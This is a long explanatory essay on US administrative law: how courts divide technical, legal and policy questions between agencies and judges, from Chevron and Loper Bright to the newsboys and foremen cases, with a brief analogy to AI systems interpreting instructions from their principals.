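# Technical, Legal and Value Questions Put to Expert Interpreters: Which Parts Can Expertise Settle?

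## The three kinds of question inside one request

Legislatures, companies and private individuals often give a task to someone who knows the subject better than they do, and they describe the task in general terms. For example, Section 109 of the Clean Air Act, the main American statute on air pollution, requires the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits that "in the judgment of the Administrator" are requisite to protect the public health, "allowing an adequate margin of safety".

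Whoever carries out that instruction has to decide what the facts are, what the words mean, and how much risk is acceptable. Knowledge of air pollution helps with the facts. People have long argued in administrative law, the law of government agencies, about whether it also gives an expert any claim to decide the meaning of the words or the acceptable risk. The same question has arisen more recently for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people instruct in ordinary language.

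### Facts, words and values

The technical component of a request is the part that evidence and specialist methods can answer, at least in principle. For a limit on ozone in the air, it includes what a given concentration does to the lungs, and in whom. Suppose, with invented numbers, that volunteers who exercise in ozone lose a lot of lung function at 80 parts per billion, a little at 60, and no measurable amount at 40. Those findings are right if they match what happens in people's lungs. Any laboratory with the equipment can check them, and a judge's or senator's opinion doesn't affect the result.

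The legal question is what the words of the instruction mean and whom they empower. Does "public health" refer to the population at large, or also to the child with severe asthma who reacts at 50? May the Administrator consider the cost of compliance? Exposure studies can't answer either question. The right answer is the best reading of the text, and lawyers test a reading by arguing from wording, structure, history and purpose. They disagree about whether a best reading always exists. The Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that every statute has one, fixed when Congress enacts it. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, thought that Congress's instructions sometimes leave a question unanswered. A court can check the agency's reading, and under current American law the court's own reading prevails.

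The value component, which here means picking the number, concerns what matters, how much, and who should bear a risk or an expense. Administrative lawyers call it "policy". A limit of 50 spares some people with asthma an afternoon of symptoms but raises costs for factories, drivers and their customers; a limit of 60 does the reverse. Critics can show that a choice is bad, for example because it contradicts the chooser's other choices or relies on a factual mistake. But two careful people who agree on every fact and on the meaning of every word can pick 50 and 60 without either making an error. One of those numbers becomes the answer only because a person entitled to choose has chosen it. The people who check that choice are those to whom the chooser answers, which for the Administrator means the President, Congress and, less directly, the voters.

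A single question often combines technical, legal and value components. For example, a physician can describe a brief, reversible loss of five percent of lung function exactly without settling whether it is a harm to "health". Lawyers call whether given facts fall under a legal term a "mixed question", and such questions cause much of the trouble.

### Congress, agencies and the courts

A US federal agency is a body that Congress creates by statute to run some part of the government's work. According to *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (Congressional Research Service, 2025), agencies write rules that bind the public, decide individual cases such as claims for benefits or licenses, and take violators to court. An agency can act only where a statute authorizes it to, and some statutes leave more to the agency than others. Sometimes Congress lets an agency define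 a term, as when it exempted "companionship services" in private homes from wage rules and left the Secretary of Labor to define them. Elsewhere it tells an agency to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". Both are delegations, in which whoever writes an instruction lets someone else make a choice within limits.

People harmed by an agency's decision can usually sue, and section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out how closely the court may review that decision. The section, printed in the U.S. Code as *Scope of review* (2011), first requires that "the reviewing court shall decide all relevant questions of law". It then lists grounds for striking down agency action, including that the action is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or, when the decision follows a formal hearing, that its findings are "unsupported by substantial evidence". An administrative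 law text on Open Casebook suggests that a better title would have been "Stringency of Review Depending on Agency Decision in Question". LSU Law's *Judicial Review* explains that judges review a decision element by element rather than as a whole. Each element has its own standard of review, the rule for how freely a court may replace the agency's answer with its own.

Courts review questions of law *de novo* (Latin for "anew"). They work out the answer themselves and owe the agency no deference, meaning they need not accept its reasonable answer if they would have answered differently. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court decided for itself that a power to waive or modify student-loan rules in an emergency did not extend to canceling some $430 billion of debt. Section 706 never uses the words "de novo" for legal questions, as the dissenters in *Loper Bright* pointed out. The majority inferred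 the standard from the fact that the section prescribes deferential review for fact-finding and policymaking but not for law. With that reading, the Court ended forty years of *Chevron* deference, under which judges had accepted agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes.

Courts review findings of fact from a formal hearing for substantial evidence, meaning evidence that a reasonable mind could accept as adequate. If a labor board hears witnesses and finds that a company dismissed a worker for testifying against it, the court upholds the finding as long as substantial evidence supports it, even if the judges would have believed the company.

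Most other agency decisions, including the factual and policy judgments behind a general rule, get arbitrary-and-capricious review. The court asks whether the agency looked at the relevant data and gave a reasoned explanation that connects the facts to its choice. An agency fails if it ignores an important part of the problem, relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court put an air-pollution rule on hold because the EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned reply to one objection from the public. The Congressional Research Service notes that an agency needs about as much evidence under this standard as under the substantial-evidence test. The practical difference is that the substantial-evidence test limits the evidence to the closed record of a hearing, while arbitrary-and-capricious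 review allows anything the agency had before it.

Under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, courts check an agency's reasoning and largely leave its value judgments alone. An agency that reverses its policy has to explain why, but it does not have to show that the new policy is better than the old one. It can therefore lawfully set one limit and later replace it with another under the same statute and on the basis of the same studies. Courts cannot review some decisions at all because the statute gives judges no standard to apply. These usually include the choice not to prosecute a particular violator.

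### The contest over labels

An agency, then, gets much more room on some components than on others, so it matters a good deal which component a disputed question belongs to. The same air limit can be argued over as a question of science, law or policy. If the EPA can present 50 as what the lung studies show, its opponents have to attack the studies, and judges defer most to agencies on scientific predictions. A manufacturer does better to argue that the statute gives the Administrator no power to guard against effects so slight, because that is a question of law, which the court decides afresh. A later Administrator who wants 60 and has no new studies will say that the margin of safety was a policy choice all along.

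A dispute over a Utah railroad shows that one word in a statute can raise several kinds of question. In 2021 the Surface Transportation Board, which licenses new rail lines, approved 88 miles of track to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The National Environmental Policy Act required the Board to write a "detailed" statement of the environmental effects first. The statement ran to more than 3,600 pages, but it did not fully analyze the extra drilling in the basin or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast that the line might bring about. A federal appeals court threw out the approval because of that gap, and the Supreme Court reversed in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The majority wrote that the meaning of "detailed" is a question of law for a court, but that which details a particular report needs is mostly a question of fact for the agency. It then described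 the same judgment as an exercise of discretion, and later called choices of this kind "policy-laden". The difference hardly mattered to the Board, since all three descriptions led to deference.

A *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), objects to how little the majority said about this first step. The Court could just as easily have decided for itself how full a "detailed" statement must be, since it has treated words at least as vague as pure questions of law before. The comment argues that the choice of label seldom mattered outside close cases when judges deferred to agencies on law as well as on fact and policy. Now that judges decide questions of law without deferring, a court without a settled method can set the level of deference one statute at a time. The comment proposes letting precedents accumulate word by word, so that "detailed"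 might always count as law and "feasible" always as discretion.

The complaint about method seems fair, but the railroad case is weaker evidence that the label decides who wins. Three justices who did not join the majority's opinion reached the same result by reading the statutes. They concluded that the Board could not lawfully have rejected the line because of drilling or refining, so it did not need to study them. The majority also gave a second reason, that the Act covers only the effects of the project at hand.

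Studies of past cases disagree about how much the standard of review affects outcomes. Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker found in 2017 that agencies won 77.4 percent of the time in the federal appeals courts when judges applied *Chevron* deference to their reading of a statute, and 53.6 percent when judges did not. But judges may have been more likely to apply deference when the agency already had the better argument, so the gap may not reflect the effect of the standard. In an earlier study of cases involving the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board, Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein found that courts upheld the agency about 64 percent of the time, whether the dispute was over law or over the reasonableness of a decision. Richard Pierce reviewed several such studies and called the differences "barely detectable". All of this work predates the 2024 ruling, which increased the difference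 between the standards, so the effect could well be larger now.

Someone must also decide which parts of a request are technical, legal or value questions. Section 706 does not define a question of law. Louis Jaffe, an administrative law scholar whom the Supreme Court quotes in *Loper Bright*, concluded that the court decides "as a 'question of law'" whether a statute gives the agency any discretion. In one sense, then, the legal question comes first, because someone must read the statute to find out who gets to choose the margin of safety.

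### Knowledge and authority

The Clean Air Act separates expert knowledge from the authority to decide. Section 109 creates an independent scientific committee of seven, which must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and a representative of the states' air pollution agencies. Every five years the committee reviews the evidence and the existing limits. It then recommends changes "as may be appropriate", and the Administrator decides. Each member may understand ozone better than the Administrator does, but the committee cannot change the limit itself.

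Courts draw the same line when an agency tells them what a statute means. The agency's reading cannot bind a judge, but it may inform one, especially where it depends on facts within the agency's field. In the words of *Skidmore*, a 1944 decision, such a reading may have "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". A judge who gives the reading only this persuasive weight rejects it if unconvinced, whereas a judge who defers accepts it anyway, as long as it is reasonable.

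Knowledge is one of the most common reasons for granting authority. The majority in the railroad case left the choice of details to the Board partly because an agency is better placed than a court to judge which facts matter to its own decision. The Supreme Court has also reasoned that where an agency has no special competence on a point, Congress presumably did not mean to give it the decision. Expertise can therefore be evidence that a decision was delegated, but whoever wrote the instruction still has to delegate it, and an expert does not gain that authority just by being well informed.

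An AI system that receives the instruction about a safe level is in much the same position as the EPA, with fewer safeguards. It may give its principal, the person or body whose instruction it carries out, a single number that combines its reading of the studies, its reading of the words and its choice of margin. No equivalent of section 706 requires anyone to separate these components, and in most uses no court will review the number. The system may know more toxicology than its principal, and perhaps more law. It is still unsettled which of the three components an expert interpreter, human or AI, can claim to decide based on its knowledge, and which someone else must authorize it to decide.

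## The fishing-monitor case: does expertise bear on what a law means?

*Loper Bright*, the decision that ended *Chevron* deference, began as a dispute over who should pay for observers on herring boats. The Magnuson-Stevens Act of 1976 put fishing within 200 nautical miles of the American coast under federal management. Regional councils write a plan for each fishery, which the National Marine Fisheries Service, a federal agency, approves and issues as binding rules. A plan may require boats to carry observers who collect data on the catch. The Act makes three groups pay for their observers: foreign vessels, boats in certain quota programs, and boats in the North Pacific fisheries. It caps the fee for the two American groups at two or three percent of the value of the catch. It has no provision requiring Atlantic herring boats to pay.

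The government at one point paid for all the observers that the Atlantic herring plan required. In 2020 the agency adopted a rule that aimed to put an observer on half of all herring trips. If the agency wanted an observer on a trip but did not pay for one, the owner had to hire one. The agency estimated the cost at up to $710 a day, enough to cut an owner's annual returns by as much as 20 percent. Several family businesses sued, as did the owners of two ships that freeze their catch at sea and stay out for 10 to 14 days, compared with two to four for most boats. Those ships could have to carry an observer on a trip declared for herring even if they caught no herring.

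Fisheries science can help in designing a monitoring program, for example by estimating how many trips observers must sample before the catch figures are accurate enough to manage the stock. But the owners accepted that the agency could put observers on their boats, and objected only to paying for them. They argued that the Act provided for such payment by three other groups, and that Congress had therefore not authorized it for them. One judge on the federal appeals court in Washington agreed. The other two found the Act not "wholly unambiguous" and deferred to the agency. In the freezer ships' case, the appeals court in Boston relied on the usual practice that businesses bear the cost of complying with regulations, and on a section of the Act that penalizes owners who fail to pay for observer services. A marine biologist has no advantage in making or judging any of these arguments.

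### A factory under a bubble

The rule of deference that the judges applied came from a dispute about factories. The Clean Air Act required a permit for building or modifying a "stationary source" of air pollution. Suppose a plant installs a boiler that emits 40 tons a year and shuts down a furnace that emitted 50. If each piece of equipment is a source, the boiler needs a permit. If the whole plant is one source, its emissions have fallen by 10 tons and the plant needs no permit. The EPA allowed states to use the plant-wide meaning, and the Supreme Court upheld that choice in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984).

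The Court set out two steps. Judges first used the ordinary tools of legal interpretation to decide whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, they applied Congress's answer, whatever the agency's view. If the statute was silent or ambiguous on the point, they accepted the agency's reading as long as it was permissible, even if they would have chosen another. In the factory case the Court concluded that Congress had not settled the matter and that the plant-wide reading was reasonable, even though the EPA had changed its interpretation from time to time.

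An engineer could calculate what either meaning would do to a plant's emissions, but Justice Kagan's *Loper Bright* dissent described the choice between them as one between promoting economic growth and reducing pollution further. The 1984 *Chevron* opinion left that choice to the EPA because judges are not experts in the field and do not belong to a political branch. Hammond (2024), in *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright*, points out that courts have used "expertise" to mean an agency's familiarity with a statute it helped put into effect, its experience of making policy, or its command of science. Hammond places *Chevron* under policy, so the most famous precedent for deferring to expert agencies was only partly about technical knowledge.

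### The majority's argument and Kagan's reply

Six Supreme Court justices voted to overrule *Chevron*, mainly on the basis of section 706. They also had to answer the practical argument that Congress would surely want experts to resolve whatever it had left unclear.

The majority first denied that an ambiguity in a statute delegates the power to interpret it to an agency. Congress may leave a phrase unclear because it never considered the question, or because language is imprecise. Courts routinely face unclear statutes in cases that involve no agency, and they keep working until they find the best reading. In the majority's view, an agency's involvement cannot change what the words mean, so a permissible reading is wrong if it is not the best one.

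The majority held that agencies have "no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities", whereas courts do, and that deferring makes least sense when the ambiguity concerns the scope of the agency's own power. The herring boat owners' complaint involved such an ambiguity. Yet *Chevron* required judges to defer on ambiguities of every sort, including those that had little to do with the agency's technical field.

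The majority gave technical ambiguities to the courts as well. It noted that judges had interpreted technical statutes before 1984, and that the parties know the subject and explain it to them. The agency explains it too, and its reading may be "especially informative" to the extent that it rests on "factual premises" within its expertise. The majority concluded that a court can use the agency's knowledge without giving the agency the last word. This seems to be the strongest step in the argument, since it answers the worry that judges lack technical knowledge without denying that agencies know things judges don't.

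In dissent, Kagan accused the majority of misdescribing the questions at stake. Judges applying *Chevron* deferred to an agency only if their own legal skills had failed to produce an answer at the first step. Kagan argued that the remaining questions called for something other than legal skill. Some were scientific, such as whether a certain polymer counts as a "protein". Others required long experience with a program. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, adjusts its payments to hospitals for wages in their "geographic area", which by its dictionary definition could be anything from a census tract to a region of several states. The health department can calculate what hospitals would be paid under each definition and ask them about it. Other questions were trade-offs, such as how many sightseeing flights are compatible with restoring the "natural quiet" of the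 Grand Canyon. Kagan called it "malarkey" that courts have special competence in such matters and agencies have none.

Kagan agreed that an ambiguity is not always a delegation. She described *Chevron* as a default rule, a guess about what Congress would generally want when it had not said. Congress could have rejected the rule at any time in forty years, and the people who drafted its statutes knew about it, yet Kagan could find only two statutes that did so. The majority called this presumption a fiction. It also objected that judges had never agreed on how unclear a statute must be before they should defer to the agency, so one judge might find ambiguity everywhere while another never found it.

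### What an expert can know about a word

Whether knowing a subject helps a person know what a legislature meant depends on what the knowledge is for.

Expertise helps most directly as evidence of usage. Legislators often borrow words from a trade or a science, and someone in the field can report how people there used a word when Congress enacted the law. That report can be checked against documents from the time. It won't settle whether Congress intended the specialist sense or the everyday one, but a judge who has never heard of the specialist sense may not realize there is a question. Officials who helped draft a law know even more. In 1878 the Supreme Court called the officers concerned "masters of the subject" and observed that they had often drafted the laws they later had to interpret. But an agency loses this advantage when those officials leave. A biologist who joined the fisheries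 agency in 2015 may be an expert on herring without knowing what Congress intended in 1976.

An expert can also predict what would happen under each reading. Suppose an engineer shows that under one meaning of "source" almost no existing plant would ever need a permit. That counts against the meaning only if Congress wanted to bring existing plants under the permit system, which someone has to determine by reading the statute. The engineer's finding is one premise of a legal argument, and a lawyer without it could easily reach the wrong conclusion. The majority's phrase "no special competence" is therefore too sweeping if it covers such knowledge. The majority came close to admitting this when it called readings that rest on an agency's factual expertise especially informative.

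Sometimes usage and consequences leave more than one plausible reading. Kagan thought this was true of "stationary source", and neither legal training nor engineering seems to equip anyone to choose between economic growth and cleaner air. Kagan's argument then has to rest on the agency's accountability to an elected President rather than its knowledge. Accountability and knowledge can even conflict, since chemists who understand polymers do not answer to voters, while political appointees, who do so indirectly, may know little chemistry.

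The majority avoided this problem by holding that a statute always has a best reading. Judges can disagree about a statute that has a best reading, just as people can disagree about a sum that has an answer. Still, careful judges with the same text and tools disagreed in the herring case. A judge who announces the best reading of such a text may in practice be making the choice that Kagan wanted to leave to the agency.

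The agency's knowledge also mattered little later in the herring litigation. The Supreme Court sent both cases back without deciding who must pay for monitoring. In July 2025, in *Relentless Inc. v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, Judge William Smith upheld the monitoring rule for the second time. He had deferred to the agency under *Chevron* in 2021, but this time he used his independent judgment. He relied on the usual practice about compliance costs, on the section that penalizes nonpayment, and on a clause that lets plans include whatever measures are "necessary and appropriate" for conserving the fishery, which he read as a broad delegation. He drew on fisheries science only through Congress's findings in the Act about the damage that overfishing does and the need for reliable data. The owners appealed, as their lawyers at the New Civil Liberties Alliance announced in *After Ending Chevron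 Deference* (2025), and outside groups such as the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026) were still filing briefs in January 2026.

### How much weight should persuasion carry?

After *Loper Bright*, an agency can influence a court's reading of a statute only through the persuasive weight that *Skidmore* described, unless the statute gives the agency the decision. In *Skidmore*, a dispute about wages and hours, the Court thought that the official who ran the wage program had more specialized experience and wider information than a judge was likely to get from a single case. How much the official's opinion should count depended on how thoroughly the official had considered the matter, whether the reasoning was valid, whether the opinion was consistent with earlier and later statements, and anything else that made it convincing.

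A judge doesn't need the agency's expertise to apply the factors that the Court named. A judge who knows nothing about pesticides can still see whether the agency considered the obvious alternatives, and whether it took the opposite view four years earlier. Consistency matters because a reading that changes with each new President probably reflects politics more than knowledge of the statute. Such reversals may have been less common than critics of *Chevron* believed. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash* describes research by Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack on decisions of the Washington appeals court from 2004 onward. They found that agencies rarely abandoned a reading once a court had upheld it under *Chevron*.

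An agency can still influence a judge considerably by persuasion. Sohoni notes in *Chevron's Legacy* that a judge who draws on informative agency views may find the agency's reading best, even where the bare text would lead a novice to a different one. In such a case, the result is the same as it would have been under deference.

McGinnis and Pillari (2026) worry about that possibility in *Against Deferential Skidmore*. They distinguish two versions of *Skidmore*. Under the "educational" version, a judge learns from the agency's explanation and credits it as far as it is convincing, as with any other party's. Under the "deferential" version, the judge gives the agency's reading extra weight because it is the agency's. McGinnis and Pillari think that section 706 allows only the educational version, and they describe agency expertise as "a source of illumination, not authority". They also object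 that the government is a party to these cases. A company may employ equally good scientists, but no court would give its reading of a statute extra weight for that reason. They do accept some extra weight for the views of officials who were in government when Congress passed the law, since modern judges can't recover what those officials knew.

According to McGinnis and Pillari, appeals courts have already divided over this. The Ninth Circuit gave weight to an immigration board's reading partly because of the board's "relative expertness". The Fourth Circuit sent a prison case back so that the trial judge could consider the Bureau of Prisons' view under *Skidmore*. The Fifth Circuit sees no role for such weight, reasoning that an agency with the best reading doesn't need deference and an agency without it isn't entitled to any.

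The Fifth Circuit's reasoning assumes that the judge already knows which reading is best. Extra weight would matter earlier, while the judge is unsure. A judge hesitating between two readings learns something if the people who have run a program for thirty years all favor one. McGinnis and Pillari can reply that the judge should ask them for their reasons and weigh those instead. That is a good reply as long as the officials can state their reasons and the judge can follow them.

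Fitzhenry and Canaparo (2025), in *Judicial Humility and Reticence in Administrative Law*, think that judges can normally learn what an agency's experts know. They build on work by Paul Ray, who argues that expertise justifies deference only if the agency has it, the decision requires it, the agency actually uses it, and the court can't acquire it without undue effort or expense. Ray finds that courts regularly examine the first three conditions but assume the fourth is met. Yet before a rule comes out, an agency's scientists have to explain it to political appointees who often have little training in the field. Fitzhenry and Canaparo argue that if the scientists can teach the appointees, they can teach judges. They also doubt that agencies' conclusions are purely expert ones. Agencies make value judgments while developing a rule, some of them openly political, and a judge who understood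 the technical part would be better able to identify them.

The herring rule fails Ray's test early because reading the payment provisions took no special knowledge. The comparison between judges and appointees looks weaker when a term is truly technical. An appointee can spend months on a rule and question the staff whenever needed, while a judge relies on briefs from opposing sides and has many other cases to decide. Ray expects the burden of teaching judges to be "quite manageable", but this is a guess about their time and aptitude.

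Kumar (2025), in *Scientific and Technical Expertise After Loper Bright*, is less hopeful about judges, whom she considers ill-equipped to understand complex scientific concepts. She expects them either to work harder or, worse, to fall back on their partisan preferences. One of her remedies is for Congress to let appeals courts hire neutral experts. That remedy assumes a judge can learn from a specialist and still make the decision, which concedes a good deal to the other side. Kumar and Ray differ mainly over who should teach the judge. An adviser hired by the court would have no stake in the outcome, whereas the agency is defending its own rule.

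There is some evidence for both of Kumar's worries, but neither piece is strong. Justice Neil Gorsuch confused nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, with the nitrogen oxides that contribute to smog in his majority opinion in *Ohio v. EPA*, which the Supreme Court decided the day before *Loper Bright*. Mondaq's *Does Loper Bright Mean the End of Deference to Agency Expertise* calls *Loper Bright* wrong, but denies that judges need scientific expertise to find the best reading of a statute. That is plainly true of the herring dispute, but less plainly so of "protein". On partisanship, Bloomberg Law's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB's Court Tests* reports that the National Labor Relations Board won 62 percent of its cases before panels made up entirely of Republican appointees, a rate nearly 30 percent lower than before panels of Democratic appointees. But many labor cases turn on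 the facts of a workplace dispute, so the gap doesn't show how judges read statutes. Kagan had better evidence, a 2018 study in which Kent Barnett, Christina Boyd and Christopher Walker found that judges were less partisan when they used the *Chevron* framework than when they reviewed an agency's reading afresh.

### What lower courts have done since 2024

Courts took up the new decision quickly. According to Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, they had cited *Chevron* about 450 times a year on average, and they cited *Loper Bright* more than 400 times in its first six months. Some scholars expected case outcomes to change much less than citations. Desai, in *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence*, reads the decision mainly as a statement of the principle that courts have the final word on law. The decision did not change what courts and agencies are each good at, and Desai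 expects that to limit its effects.

Goodwin and Holm (2026) give the fullest count so far in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, written for the Center for Progressive Reform, which favors regulation. From the first 14 months, they collected 91 lower-court cases in which judges seriously engaged with the new framework. Agencies won 52 of them (57 percent), meaning that the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute, whether or not the rule survived on other grounds. The table groups the cases by how the court decided what the statute meant.

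| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling under *Chevron* had settled it | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The court found the statute unambiguous | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| The court found that the statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The court chose the best reading, using *Skidmore* factors | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| The court chose the best reading without them | 34 | 19 | 56% |
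| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

(Goodwin and Holm print 19 percent for the unambiguous statutes, but four out of nineteen is 21.)

For comparison, Barnett and Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* covered 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. The courts upheld 71 percent of them, including those where they did not apply deference. A fall from 71 to 57 percent is more than chance would easily produce in a sample of 91, which has a margin of error of about ten points. But the two studies cover different courts, years and kinds of case, and opponents may have brought weaker or stronger challenges once the rule had changed, so we can't be confident that *Loper Bright* caused the whole fall.

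People who accept the figure draw opposite lessons from it. *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), a reply from Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which supports the decision, argues that the lower win rate shows judges doing what the Supreme Court told them to do. Lawyers at the Justice Department, which defends agencies in court, see little change. One said win rates were "pretty consistent" so far, as reported in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*. *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero, 2026) reports the department's view in January 2026 that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings, which would also be true at a rate of 57 percent.

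The differences within the table are more informative than the total. Leaving aside the five cases that earlier rulings had settled, agencies did best by far where a court found that Congress had given them discretion. As Hickman and Wildermuth write in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*, delegation has replaced ambiguity as the dividing line. The 89 percent rate is partly built into the category, because an agency that has persuaded a court it has discretion has already won most of its case. The low rate for unambiguous statutes probably has a similar explanation, since a judge who rejects an agency's reading has good reason to call the text clear.

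*Skidmore* seems to have made no difference, with agencies winning 53 percent of the cases in which courts used it and 56 percent of those in which they did not. Goodwin and Holm advise agencies and their supporters not to make it a priority. Fifteen cases are too few to support that advice, because the true win rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 75 percent. Judges may also turn to *Skidmore* mostly in close cases, and a few used its factors against the agency, for instance because the agency had departed from its past practice.

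These figures also do not test Kagan's claim that agencies are better placed to resolve scientific ambiguities, because Goodwin and Holm did not sort the cases by how technical the disputed words were. They mention "offense" and "crime of child abuse" among the terms that a court might have treated as leaving the agency discretion but did not.

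## Newsboys and asylum seekers: applying a legal word to agreed facts

The herring boat owners asked what a statute let an agency impose on a whole fleet. Other disputes concern one group of workers, one company or one family. The parties agree on what happened but disagree about whether a fairly ordinary word in the statute, such as "employee" or "persecution", covers it. An agency seems better placed to answer this kind of question than to say what a statute means in general, because the answer depends on details that its staff see every day. But each answer also settles a little more about how far the law reaches, and judges regard that as their own work.

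### The Los Angeles newsboys

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires employers to bargain with a union that their employees have chosen. In the early 1940s, four Los Angeles daily newspapers refused to bargain with a union of the men who sold their papers on the street, because they did not consider the men employees. The U.S. Supreme Court decided the dispute in *National Labor Relations Board v. Hearst Publications, Inc.* (1944).

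The National Labor Relations Board, which administers the Act, had held hearings on how the newsboys worked. Those who sold full-time were mostly grown men who stood at fixed corners, often for years, and lived on what they earned. They took papers on credit, returned the unsold copies and kept the difference between what they charged and what they paid. The publishers set the selling price, and the publishers or their district managers set the buying price. The managers also assigned the corners, told the men how to display the headlines, checked that they kept to their hours, and punished lateness with anything from a reprimand to dismissal.

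The publishers questioned some of this evidence but relied mainly on other facts. The men were not on their payrolls. The men also sold other publications, paid for any papers they lost, hired their own assistants, and bought and sold corners among themselves.

Whether these facts made the men employees depended on the legal test. The publishers wanted the common-law test, which judges had developed mainly to decide when a business must pay for harm that a worker causes. It depends on how far the business controls the worker's physical conduct on the job. The publishers argued that the newsboys were independent contractors under that test, and the federal appeals court agreed. The Board had asked instead whether the Act's purposes required it to cover these men.

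The Supreme Court chose between the tests without deferring to the Board. It found that the common-law test varied from state to state, and that even within one state the same person could be a contractor for one purpose and an employee for another. Congress had passed a national law to prevent strikes by giving workers more equal bargaining power. People who were contractors under the common law could be just as dependent on a daily wage as employees, and just as likely to strike. The Court concluded that the meaning of "employee" should depend on the economic facts of the relationship, read in light of the Act's purpose.

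The Court then left the application of that test to the Board. It would accept the Board's conclusion about particular workers as long as that conclusion had "warrant in the record" and a reasonable basis in law. The Court explained that Congress had assigned the task "primarily" to the Board, and that the Board had learned from its everyday work about working conditions in different industries, workers' need to organize, and how well collective bargaining settles their disputes.

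The second reason depends on the legal test that the Court had just chosen on its own, because that choice determined whether the Board's expertise counted. If "employee" means someone whose situation calls for collective bargaining, the Board's experience of seeing bargaining succeed and fail in many trades is relevant. But if the word refers to physical control over the work, the Board's experience of strikes is of little use, and judges have been applying that test for generations.

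Justice Owen Roberts dissented. He thought Congress had used "employee" in its traditional sense and had given the Board no power to redefine it. In his view, who counts as an employee was a question about the meaning of the Act, and therefore "a judicial and not an administrative question".

### A railroad's coal and Packard's foremen

Roberts had made much the same objection in *Gray v. Powell* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court case on which the newsboys decision relied. The Bituminous Coal Act of 1937 let an agency fix minimum prices to rescue a failing industry, and imposed a 19.5 percent tax on producers who stayed out of the scheme. Coal that a producer consumed itself was exempt. The Seaboard railway burned about a million tons a year and got roughly half of it through sets of linked contracts. It leased land with coal underneath, a contractor leased the mining equipment from the landowner,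 and Seaboard paid the contractor by the ton to dig. The parties agreed on these facts but disputed whether Seaboard was the coal's "producer".

The official in charge decided that it was not, and a majority of the Court deferred. A company clearly counts as the producer if it mines its own land with its own workers, but not if it buys the coal from a stranger. The majority thought that placing the many arrangements in between required the "expert, experienced judgment of those familiar with the industry". Congress had also specifically assigned the agency to rule on requests for exemption.

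Roberts, joined by two colleagues, replied that the facts were undisputed and the official had only decided what a word meant. The Act exempted coal that a producer "transported" to itself, and Seaboard would still be transporting its coal if it hired another carrier to move it. He saw no reason to treat hiring someone to dig the coal differently. The coal also never reached the market whose prices the Act controlled.

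The majority's appeal to expertise is hard to reconcile with its own account of the facts. The majority held it against Seaboard that the leases were short, that the railway had invested nothing in land or equipment, that it stood to make no profit or loss on the mining, and that it could cancel if coal became cheaper elsewhere. A commercial lawyer could have found all of this in the contracts. Knowledge of the coal industry would have helped show whether such arrangements were undermining the price scheme, but the majority cited no finding about that. Its better argument was that Congress had given the decision to the agency.

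Three years after the newsboys case, the U.S. Supreme Court again had to decide who was an "employee", and this time it did not defer. The Packard Motor Car Company, which employed about 32,000 ordinary workers and 1,100 foremen, refused to bargain with a union the foremen had formed. It argued that foremen belonged on the employer's side because the Act defined "employer" to include "any person acting in the interest of an employer". The majority in *Packard Co. v. Labor Board* (1947) held that foremen were employees in both the technical and the everyday sense. It reasoned that every worker acts in the employer's interest, and that the definition only made companies answerable for what their agents did.

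The Board won, but the majority gave its opinion no weight on this point, which it called a "naked question of law". The Board had changed its mind more than once about whether foremen could form a bargaining unit of their own, and the majority remarked that if it had to rely on the Board for the meaning of the Act, the inconsistency "would leave us in the dark". But the majority treated the choice of bargaining unit, meaning which grades of foreman should bargain together, as a matter of "informed discretion" that courts should rarely disturb. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, found no sign that Congress had thought about supervisors at all, and warned that on the majority's reading even vice-presidents could unionize.

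One can reconcile the two labor cases, but the difference between them is one of degree. Whether foremen as a class fall under the Act depends on how two definitions fit together, and hardly at all on the details of a foreman's day. The newsboys' result depended on prices, corners and hours. But there, too, the Board had ruled on a class of workers in Los Angeles, and nobody expected each newsboy to get a separate hearing.

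### Congress steps in, and critics count the exceptions

In June 1947, three months after the Packard decision, Congress rejected both results by passing the Labor Management Relations Act, which removed supervisors and independent contractors from the definition of "employee". A House committee complained that the Board had invented a new meaning for an old word. In *Edward G. Budd Manufacturing Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court then sent another dispute about a foremen's union back to the appeals court to consider the effect of the new law.

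After Congress amended the law to restore the common-law test, the Supreme Court still deferred to the Board on who counted as an employee. In *NLRB v. United Insurance Co.* (1968), the Court considered whether an insurance company's door-to-door agents were employees or contractors. It acknowledged that applying the common-law test required no special expertise that judges lacked, so it no longer relied on the Board's experience of labor relations, one of the two reasons given for deference in the newsboys case. It accepted the Board's answer because the Board had heard the witnesses and had chosen between two fairly conflicting views.

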